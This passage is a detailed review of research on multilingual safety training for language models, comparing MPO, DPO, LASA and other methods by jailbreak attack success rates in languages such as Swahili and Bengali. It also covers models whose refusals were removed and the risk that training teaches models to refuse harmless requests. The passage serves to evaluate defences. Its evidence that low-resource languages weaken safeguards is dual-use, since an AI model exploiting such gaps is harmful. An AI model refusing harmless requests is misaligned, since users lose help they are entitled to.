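Training with DPO left Qwen3's rate in Swahili unchanged at 94.92%. MPO did much better than DPO in Swahili on three of the four models.

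In the other five languages, by contrast, MPO was well behind DPO on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. It left Qwen2.5 slightly less safe than before training, mainly because the Javanese rate rose from 15.56% to 31.43%. The same two models showed the same split on a second set of prompts, from PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaged over all ten languages on MultiJail, MPO beat DPO only on Qwen3.

Results also worsened in some languages that MPO had trained on. Llama-3's Bengali rate on MultiJail rose from 13.97% to 22.22%, and its English rate rose from 2.54% to 5.40%. But on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the Bengali rate fell from 15.40% to 7.40%, so the damage depends on the test. Llama-3 lost very little general ability with MPO, but a good deal with DPO and most of the other baselines.

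#### How close the rerun was to the original

Qin and colleagues trained MPO themselves but built the answer pairs differently. Zhao and colleagues used the model's own English refusals and translated each pair, so the English and Bengali gaps were measured on the same two answers. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new refusal and a new harmful answer in the language of each prompt. This probably makes the Bengali text more fluent, but the English target now comes from a different pair of answers to the same prompt, which weakens the case for matching gaps example by example.

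They also used Qwen3-32B, an open model, instead of GPT-4o to write the training answers for Qwen3-8B. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, MPO's average rate rose from 9.08% to 13.04%, while DPO's rose from 18.90% to 21.28%. MPO was still clearly better, but its rate rose more than DPO's, which fits poorly with the claim that an English target makes MPO less sensitive to poor data.

The comparison between MPO and SDRRL (the older self-distillation method) also depends on the judge. On Qwen3, they are nearly tied with GPT-4o as the judge, at 9.08% for MPO and 9.12% for SDRRL, but SDRRL does better with GPT-5.5, at 4.61% against 5.28% for MPO.

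#### What MSD adds on the English target

MSD uses the model's English behavior as the standard but doesn't use reward gaps, and some of its results can be compared with MPO's. As in MPO, the copy that supplies the standard has to stay frozen. When the researchers moved this copy 5% of the way toward the model in training at each update, Qwen3's average on MultiJail rose from 21.68% before training to 35.49%. With a frozen copy, it fell to 10.04%.

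English was a slightly better source than Chinese for Qwen3 (10.04% against 11.79%). Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen2.5 with MPO, so the best source may depend on the model or the method.

### Training on English, Chinese and Korean

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used only three training languages, which left seven for testing. Its method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), trains a small classifier on a middle layer of the model to detect harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse when the classifier flags a request. The classifier stays in place after training, whereas MPO only changes the model's weights.

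They reran MPO as one of six baselines. These are attack success rates on MultiJail in percent, again for held-out languages only, with the averages calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Held-out languages | Untrained | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| | Average of the other five | 12.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
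| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 56 | 57 | 45 | 46 | 13 |
| | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 5 |
| | Average of the other five | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

(The table omits DPO because the paper gives two different Swahili figures for Llama, 19% and 29%.)

In Thai, Arabic, Italian, Javanese and Vietnamese, nearly any safety training in the three stronger languages was enough, but Swahili was the exception. On Qwen2.5, between 43% and 56% of Swahili answers were safe with the six baselines, compared with 87% with LASA. MPO was in the middle of the baselines, level with ORPO and, on Llama, behind KTO.

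KTO is the best control for LASA because LASA's second stage uses the same kind of loss. The drop from 57% to 13% for Qwen in Swahili therefore comes mostly from the classifier. Nearly all the published rates are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

#### Two ways of counting the same model

The untrained Qwen2.5 has a Swahili attack success rate of 56% in the tests by Yang, Liu and colleagues, but 99.05% in those by Qin and colleagues and 98.10% in those by Zhao and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the judge's instructions. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only two labels, safe and unsafe, and told it to call an answer safe if it contained nothing unsafe, so gibberish counted as safe. The rule used in the other tests counts gibberish as a successful attack.

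This gives a rough answer to a question the MPO paper left open. Somewhat more than half of Qwen's Swahili answers to harmful prompts are probably harmful, and most of the rest are incoherent or off-topic. The answer is rough because the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the Swahili answers in a small check, the lowest figure for any language, and the check used Llama's answers rather than Qwen's.

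The counting rule may also explain why MPO's large Swahili lead over DPO on Qwen2.5 disappears in the LASA experiments, where the two methods are at 46% and 47%. If MPO mostly turned incoherent answers into recognizable refusals, the improvement would appear only under the stricter rule. The studies also used different training data and languages, so this is a guess. Separate counts of harmful and incoherent answers for MPO and DPO would show whether it is right, but Qin and colleagues published them only for MSD.

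### Comparisons in languages that MPO trained on

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared MPO with a method that finds chains of neurons involved in English refusals and fine-tunes only those neurons, using refusals in several languages. They also included an earlier method that updates individual safety neurons shared between languages. The table shows average attack success rates in percent over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili:

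| Model | Test | MPO | Shared neurons | Neuron chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 7.36 | 3.30 | 2.29 |
| | AdvBench-X | 2.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 6.22 | 5.27 | 4.58 |
| | AdvBench-X | 3.11 | 1.81 | 1.00 |

This is not an independent test of MPO. All 55 numbers for Llama on MultiJail, covering the untrained model, MPO and the nine other methods from the MPO paper, match the published ones to two decimal places. New training and judging wouldn't reproduce them so exactly, so the researchers almost certainly copied them. The two papers also share an author, Tat-Seng Chua.

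Copying published figures is common, and it avoids the risk that a careless rerun would understate MPO's results. But it also means the models weren't trained under the same conditions. On Llama, the neuron-chain method used a learning rate more than thirty times MPO's, so some of its lead could come from stronger training.

Miao and colleagues ran a better control on their own data by fine-tuning an equally large set of randomly chosen neuron chains. On Llama, the random chains gave 8.96% on MultiJail and the selected chains gave 4.97%, so the selection does seem to help. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small add-on to the weights, gave 5.94%. The LoRA training used no English reward gap or harmful answers, yet its result is about the same as MPO's published average of 5.98%, although the two averages cover different languages.

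Two other recent methods would have been useful to compare with MPO. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits a model without the usual training, and *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) enforces consistency between languages without needing answers in the weaker ones. Neither appears in any of these three comparisons, so there are no shared figures for ranking them.

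### Why some languages benefit and others don't

Safety training can only reach a held-out language through weights that the language shares with the training languages. Miao and colleagues express this with a standard approximation. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the loss on the training languages and $L_u$ the loss on safe answers in a held-out language $u$. After one small update with step size $\eta$, the held-out loss changes by about

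$$\Delta L_u \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_u \cdot \nabla L_{\text{train}}.$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the update then makes the model safer in the held-out language too. If the languages use unrelated parts of the network, the product is near zero and the update has almost no effect on safety in the held-out language. If the product is negative, the model becomes less safe in that language, which might have happened with Javanese in the MPO rerun.

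There is some evidence that this sharing affects safety in languages other than English. The researchers found neuron chains that a model uses to refuse requests in both English and another language, and replaced their activity with its average on harmless prompts. Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench-X, averaged over the languages other than English, rose from 31.41% to 52.73%. Doing the same to random chains left it at 31.22%. Languages that shared more chains with English were also safer before the intervention.

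The researchers also tested Gemma-2 on held-out languages by removing one language at a time from training. MultiJail rates fell in all five languages. Korean went from 10.16% to 1.90%, Nepali from 13.65% to 2.86%, and Bengali only from 13.02% to 7.30%. Nepali's large drop is surprising because the researchers single it out as a language with little training text that may depend more on direct examples. The exact sizes of the gains are doubtful, since the untrained Bengali figure is 20.32% elsewhere in the same paper. The researchers did not run this test on any other method.

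How much carries over to other languages also depends on the model. Training on English alone cut Gemma's average rate on MultiJail from 12.32% to 3.87%, while training on all the languages cut it to 2.29%. Qwen3's rate was still 23.39% after English-only training, compared with 8.29% after training on all the languages. The paper's figures for Qwen3 before this training are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether English-only training helped it at all.

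#### Understanding the request

A model can't refuse a request because it is harmful unless it can tell that it is harmful. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this by training their classifier on English, Chinese and Korean and measuring how well it recognized harmful prompts in Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 family, its accuracy rose with the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, following the curve

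$$\text{accuracy} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b \cdot \text{MMLU}}\right),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Accuracy rises quickly while a model is learning the basics of the language and then levels off near $c$. The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.988$), but a curve with three adjustable constants will fit one small family of models fairly easily. Fits for other models and languages were looser, at about 0.90 on average.

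The position of the classifier gives stronger evidence that Llama has much of the information it needs to refuse in Swahili, and that ordinary training in other languages fails to make full use of it. In Llama's middle layers, the same question in English and Swahili produces similar internal states, while near the output the states group by language. The average attack success rate was 2.8% with the classifier on the middle layer and 8.0% with it on the final layer, which was worse than KTO with no classifier.

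Emoji prompts are a more extreme case of an unfamiliar language. When each emoji stood fairly directly for a word, MPO cut the attack success rate from 29% to 10%, and LASA cut it to 3%. When the meaning took several steps to work out, MPO cut the rate from 33% to 21%, and LASA cut it to 11%. ORPO did best on these multi-step prompts, at 4%, which is hard to explain if the classifier's kind of understanding is all that matters.

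#### Writing the refusal

Because the scoring rule counts gibberish as a successful attack, a model must be able to write a refusal as well as understand the request. Qwen3 scores 42.72% on a Swahili knowledge exam and 31.2% on Swahili math problems, compared with 36.43% and 30.4% for Llama-3. Yet after MSD, attacks in Swahili succeeded 67.62% of the time against Qwen3 and 4.13% of the time against Llama-3. Both tests require only a letter or a number as the final answer, so they hardly measure whether a model can write Swahili.

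Qwen3 apparently can't answer reliably in Swahili. In that language, 60.95% of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant and 6.67% were unsafe, for a total of 67.62%. Qin and colleagues report that such invalid answers are a problem only for the Qwen models in Swahili and are negligible elsewhere.

One of the paper's examples shows both kinds of failure. A Swahili prompt asks about prostituting a family member. Without further training, Qwen3 misreads it as a question about wedding money and then keeps repeating the same few Swahili words. The DPO version does much the same. After MSD, the model identifies the request correctly in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer is still nonsense. More safety training is unlikely to fix that, because the model needs either more training in Swahili or to be allowed to refuse in English.

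## Effects on fluency, general ability and willingness to answer

If a farmer asks a chat model in Swahili how to kill rats in stored maize, safety training could spoil the answer in four ways. The model could write broken Swahili, answer in English, give wrong advice, or refuse because the question mentions killing. These problems with fluency, language choice, general ability and willingness to answer can occur separately, but most tests detect only one of them or merge several into a single score.

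### MPO's scores by language

Zhao and colleagues ran three tests before and after MPO training. M-MMLU and MGSM check only a letter or a number, so they hardly test how well a model writes. The MT-Bench grades, from 1 to 10, cover whole answers and so mix all four problems. These are Llama-3.1's results (the M-MMLU and MGSM scores are percentages of correct answers):

| Language | MT-Bench, untrained | MT-Bench, MPO | MT-Bench, MPO without retention term | M-MMLU, untrained | M-MMLU, MPO | MGSM, untrained | MGSM, MPO |
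|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.31 | 7.25 | 7.19 | 67.70 | 67.10 | 88.00 | 88.00 |
| Chinese | 5.38 | 5.32 | 5.09 | 51.30 | 50.70 | 67.20 | 68.40 |
| Japanese | 4.88 | 5.26 | 4.41 | 47.90 | 48.40 | – | – |
| Korean | 5.22 | 5.44 | 5.27 | 43.30 | 42.40 | – | – |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.38 | 4.79 | 47.60 | 47.70 | – | – |
| Bengali | 3.98 | 4.11 | 3.46 | 41.40 | 40.10 | 12.40 | 12.00 |
| Swahili | 3.98 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 40.60 | 38.70 | 40.80 | 53.60 |
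| Average | 5.17 | 5.25 | 4.86 | 48.54 | 47.87 | 52.10 | 55.50 |

On MT-Bench, the average over the six target languages rose from 4.81 to 4.92, mostly because of Japanese and Korean. The change is too small to count as an improvement, but it makes serious damage unlikely.

General knowledge suffered slightly, with the largest losses in Swahili and Bengali. The full MMLU exam has about 14,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, Swahili's drop of 1.9 points is probably not chance. The nine other training methods also lowered Llama's M-MMLU average, by between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and only DPO lowered it more than MPO did. (Several rows for these methods seem to list the languages in a different order, so only the averages are comparable.)

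The gain on MGSM comes almost entirely from Swahili, where Llama solved 134 of 250 problems instead of 102. It is strange that training on refusals improved arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it. The English target can't be the reason, because supervised fine-tuning and ORPO raised the Swahili score just as much.

Average scores for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 barely changed. Gemma-2 went from 6.76 to 6.80 on MT-Bench and from 58.45 to 58.41 on M-MMLU, and Qwen2.5's changes were similarly small.

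### What protects general ability

Zhao and colleagues write that competing methods keep a model's abilities intact because they typically penalize drift from the original model. This can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has no reference model and no such penalty, yet Llama scored 5.35 on MT-Bench after SimPO training, the same as after DPO. A simpler reason is that a few hundred updates at a tiny learning rate don't change a model much.

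MPO does seem to need protection, perhaps because it pushes so hard on pairs with small gaps. The retention term, which keeps the model's hidden states on English prompts close to their original values, supplies it. Without this term, Llama's MT-Bench average fell from 5.25 to 4.86, below the untrained model's 5.17. The average attack success rate also fell, from 5.98% to 4.87%, so the term costs a little safety. (The cost is smaller if the first figure should be 5.50%, as the individual languages suggest.)

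The term, a constraint on English prompts, was meant to protect English, but it helped other languages more. Removing it lowered the English score by only 0.06, compared with 0.85 for Japanese, 0.65 for Bengali and 0.59 for Arabic. The other languages probably benefited because they share much of the network with English. An update that leaves the English hidden states alone has to avoid disturbing the shared parts, which Bengali and Japanese also depend on.

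Zhao and colleagues gave the retention term the same weight as the reward-gap term and report no results for other weights. A larger weight on the retention term might have prevented the drops in M-MMLU scores for Swahili and Bengali, or it might have weakened the safety training.

### When the target gap is too large

Developers can make a model safer by replacing the English gap with a larger constant, but beyond some point its answers get worse. These are Llama's results with constant targets:

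| Target gap | Average ASR on MultiJail (%) | MT-Bench, average | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.91 | 5.17 | 7.31 | 5.22 | 5.43 |
| 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 | 7.26 | 5.18 | 5.02 |
| 2.0 | 2.12 | 4.47 | 7.04 | 5.26 | 3.43 |
| 5.0 | 3.23 | 4.69 | 7.34 | 5.22 | 3.88 |
| 10.0 | 2.43 | 4.16 | 6.88 | 4.20 | 3.06 |
| 20.0 | 3.39 | 4.65 | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.03 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive weight changes, which they say make the model collapse, but they don't report measuring those changes. The model still scores around 7 in English, so "collapse" is too strong a word.

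The definition of the gap suggests a more specific explanation. Let $a$ be the refusal's average log-probability per token and $b$ the harmful answer's, so that the gap is $g = a - b$. A log-probability can't be positive, so $a \le 0$ and therefore

$$b = a - g \le -g.$$

A gap of 10 requires the harmful answer's tokens to have an average log-probability of −10 or less, even if the model gives the refusal a probability of 1. A typical token of the harmful answer then has a probability of at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that picked tokens uniformly at random would give each one a log-probability of about −11.8. A gap of 20 would require the model to give the tokens of a coherent answer far lower probabilities than random picking would.

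Most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless. Arabic instructions for making a bomb use the same grammar and connecting words as instructions for baking bread, and many of the same verbs. Up to a point, the model can widen the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers by learning to refuse bomb requests. To widen it much further, the model has to lower the probability of ordinary Arabic in response to those requests. Because its weights are shared, some of this reduction is likely to carry over to harmless answers.

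The push against a token also doesn't fade as the token becomes unlikely. A model gives each token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities with

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If training lowers $\log p_l$ for a rejected token $l$, a small step of size $\eta$ on the scores changes them by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j.$$

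The rejected token's score falls by $0.5\eta$ when $p_l$ is 0.5 and by $0.999\eta$ when $p_l$ is 0.001, even though the model would almost never write the token in the second case. The tokens that were already likely gain the most, which makes the model's writing more rigid. With a target of 1.58, MPO stops widening the gap once it reaches that value. The gap probably never reaches a target of 10 in a few hundred updates, so MPO keeps widening it until training ends.

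This would also explain why a target of 20 did no more damage than a target of 10. Adam, the optimizer most researchers use for such training, rescales updates so that a larger loss doesn't produce proportionally larger steps. If Zhao and colleagues used it, training would have been much the same with either target, and the difference in scores may be ordinary variation between runs.

The explanation fits the target of 2.0 less well. That target is only 0.42 above the harmless constant of 1.58, yet Arabic lost 1.59 points on MT-Bench and Korean lost nothing. One bad training run could explain this. Llama might also have started refusing harmless questions in Arabic or answering them in English, and GPT-4o could have graded either response low. Reading a few dozen of the Arabic answers would show whether Llama did either.

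### Copying translated answers

Losses that directly raise the probability of the preferred answer can also teach a model the awkward phrasing of a machine translation. Three of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested work this way: supervised fine-tuning, CPO and ORPO. Their results for Gemma-2 suggest that the copying can be harmful:

| Gemma-2 | Copies the preferred answer | MT-Bench, average | M-MMLU, average | MGSM, Bengali | MGSM, Swahili |
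|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 6.76 | 58.45 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 6.48 | 58.83 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| CPO | Yes | 6.55 | 58.87 | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| ORPO | Yes | 6.60 | 58.91 | 49.6 | 65.2 |
| DPO | No | 6.86 | 58.34 | 67.6 | 73.6 |
| SimPO | No | 6.73 | 58.47 | 67.2 | 75.2 |
| MPO | No | 6.80 | 58.41 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

The three copying methods have the lowest MT-Bench averages of all ten methods, and they cut Gemma's Bengali math score by a quarter to a third. Gemma's math scores in English and Chinese stayed about the same, so the training didn't damage arithmetic in general. The same three methods have the highest averages on M-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so a developer who relied on that exam would have picked versions of Gemma that had become worse at reasoning in Bengali.

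Llama's MT-Bench averages are also lowest with the copying methods, but unlike Gemma's, its MGSM averages are highest with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. Gemma started with much better Bengali and Swahili than Llama, so copying Google's translations could do it more harm.

Language-imbalance-driven rewarding carries the same risk, because its loss includes a likelihood term and its preferred answers are the model's own translations from English. Yang and colleagues took this term from earlier work that had found it crucial. They used it in every run of their method, so their experiments can't show how much it helps or harms.

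The researchers offer two reasons not to worry about translation-like prose. They cite other studies to argue that language models translate more naturally than older systems. They also argue that because the model translated the training data itself, while other systems translated the test questions, training on one kind of translation shouldn't inflate scores on the other. This second argument concerns the fairness of the tests and doesn't show that the trained model writes natural German. The researchers acknowledge that self-translated answers may contain artifacts that lower their quality, and they didn't ask native speakers to read the results.

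The ability tests suggest that the training did not harm general ability. After two rounds, Llama-3's average on multilingual MT-Bench rose from 6.80 to 7.51, with the largest gains in Russian (5.86 to 7.37) and German (6.36 to 7.62). Averages on four multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. In a separate run on math problems, accuracy in five languages left out of training rose by an average of 16.2 points after one round, compared with 4.9 points for training that only imitated translated answers. Contrasting better answers with worse ones therefore seems to help these languages more than imitation does.

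These results all come from training on harmless prompts. When Zhao and colleagues used the same loss for safety training, Llama's failure rates in Bengali and Swahili rose to about 80%, but they published no ability scores for that model. An MT-Bench score in Bengali would have helped to show whether the model had lost its ability to use the language or had only stopped refusing.

### Answering in the user's language

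Language-imbalance-driven rewarding makes Llama-3 reply in the wrong language less often, because some of the rejected answers contain that mistake. In the math experiments, where the prompt named the language to use, Llama-3 answered 7.6% of Russian prompts in another language before training and 0.4% after. The improvement also spread to Japanese, which wasn't in the main training data. After one round, translated English answers had a much smaller lead over direct Japanese ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to fewer wrong-language answers to Japanese prompts.

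The GPT-4 judge penalized answers in the wrong language, so part of the rise in win rates comes from using the right language rather than from better answers. The judge's instructions for the win rates didn't include fluency.

Safety training can have the opposite effect. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) measured language choice, fluency and ability after training on refusals in up to 12 European languages. It used ordinary DPO without an English-derived target, so its results show the possible effects of preference training on refusals, but not the effects of MPO.

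They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed by erasing the internal direction linked to refusing. They then trained these models on 2,889 harmful prompts per language, always with a refusal as the preferred answer. A large Llama model had written the refusals directly in each language, and the researchers discarded any answer in the wrong one. All the mixtures of languages that they tried made the 8B model much safer, cutting its average attack success rate from 59% to between 2% and 4%. But they also made it answer in other languages. The table shows the percentage of the 8B model's answers that were in the language of the prompt:

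| Training | German | French | Italian | Polish | Slovak | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 88.1 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 91.1 | 73.8 | 82.4 |
| All 12 languages | 56.9 | 22.3 | 62.3 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 65.7 |
| English only | 44.6 | 95.1 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 23.4 | 53.2 |
| All except English | 28.6 | 77.0 | 70.7 | 82.9 | 66.6 | 34.5 |

English-only training predictably led to more answers in the wrong language. Much more surprisingly, a model trained on almost 2,900 French refusals answered only 22% of French prompts in French. This may be partly because both answers in every training pair were in the right language, so the training never penalized answering in the wrong one. The 70B model answered nearly every prompt in the right language, except for some Italian prompts after training on all 12 languages.

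Switching languages may be part of what makes the smaller model safe. After training on French alone, it gave harmful answers to 1.9% of Slovak prompts and replied in Slovak only 7.6% of the time. After training on Italian alone, it replied in Slovak 78.6% of the time, but 25.3% of its answers to Slovak prompts were harmful. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that forcing a small model to keep to the user's language can make it less safe. That is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation between training runs, because none of the runs forced the model to keep to the user's language.

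GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the seven ordinary chat models in the same study, almost always refuses with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the prompt. English refusals may also account for some of MPO's safety improvement in Swahili. The judge in the MPO experiments labeled English translations of the answers, so it would have counted an English refusal to a Swahili prompt as safe, and Zhao and colleagues don't report which language the answers were in.

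### Fluency and correctness after ordinary DPO

To measure fluency, Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness (whether it completed the task). The researchers' low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have much more training text than Swahili.

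| Model | Languages | Measure | Original chat model | Refusals removed | DPO, all 12 languages | DPO, high-resource only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | High-resource | Fluency | 3.51 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| | | Correctness | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.32 |
| | Low-resource | Fluency | 2.50 | – | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| | | Correctness | 2.67 | – | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| 70B | High-resource | Fluency | 4.47 | 4.36 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
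| | | Correctness | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.95 |
| | Low-resource | Fluency | 3.79 | 4.01 | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| | | Correctness | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 3.55 |

(The value of 4.11 is calculated from the individual languages; the published average is 4.46. The table leaves out two 8B values and two other training mixtures because the published fluency and correctness scores contain identical numbers, which suggests copying errors.)

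DPO made the 70B model's text more fluent but its answers less correct. In Latvian, for example, training on all 12 languages raised fluency from 3.70 to 4.03 and lowered correctness from 4.04 to 2.58. Measuring only fluency would have made this training look like an improvement.

The 8B model's answers in the low-resource languages were poor even before it was modified. Comparing them with the trained versions' answers is harder because the link for the 8B starting model leads to NeuralDaredevil-8B, a community model that may differ from the official chat model in more than its missing refusals. With the 8B model, even the original chat version, translating the request into English, answering it in English and translating the answer back gave better results than answering directly. This method did not improve the 70B model's results.

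General knowledge hardly changed. NASK, the Polish research institute that published the dataset, reports a loss of less than 0.6 percentage points for both models on Global MMLU, another translated version of the exam. The detailed results include a few slightly larger losses, such as the 70B model's drop from 61.3% to 60.6% in Lithuanian after training on all 12 languages. Its correctness score on everyday tasks in Lithuanian fell from 4.04 to 2.76. The stable M-MMLU scores in the MPO experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model still answers ordinary requests well.

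### Refusing harmless requests

Some of the fluent but incorrect answers may be polite refusals. A well-written refusal to rephrase a sentence would get a high grade for fluency and a low one for correctness. All the training prompts were harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so training could have taught the model to refuse every request. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't count refusals on the harmless tasks, so this is only a guess.

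MPO's training data have the same weakness. The retention term doesn't help much because it uses the English versions of the same harmful prompts, so the model never sees a harmless request during MPO training.

Zhao and colleagues don't report testing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program or which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. Their MT-Bench results give some indirect evidence about refusals. If a refusal gets a grade of 1 and Llama's other answers in the target languages average 4.9, refusing one question in ten would lower the average by about 0.4. The average rose by 0.11 instead, so Llama can't have refused many of these questions unless its other answers improved a lot. But MT-Bench questions are mostly about things like writing, math and general knowledge, which give a model little reason to refuse, so these results don't show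 how Llama handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A low attack success rate can hide this problem, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. A developer could run the matching sets of harmful and harmless prompts from those tests before and after MPO to see whether the model had learned to recognize harm or just to refuse more often. The developer would need to compare the results in each language, because a model that understands little Swahili may react to a single alarming word.

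MPO could also train on harmless requests without any change to its formula. The developer would add prompts such as the one about the frozen program, marking the helpful answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected. The reward gap would measure how strongly the model favors the helpful answer, and training would pull the Swahili gap toward the English one. But if the model also refuses the request in English, the English gap would be small or negative, and MPO would teach it to refuse in Swahili.
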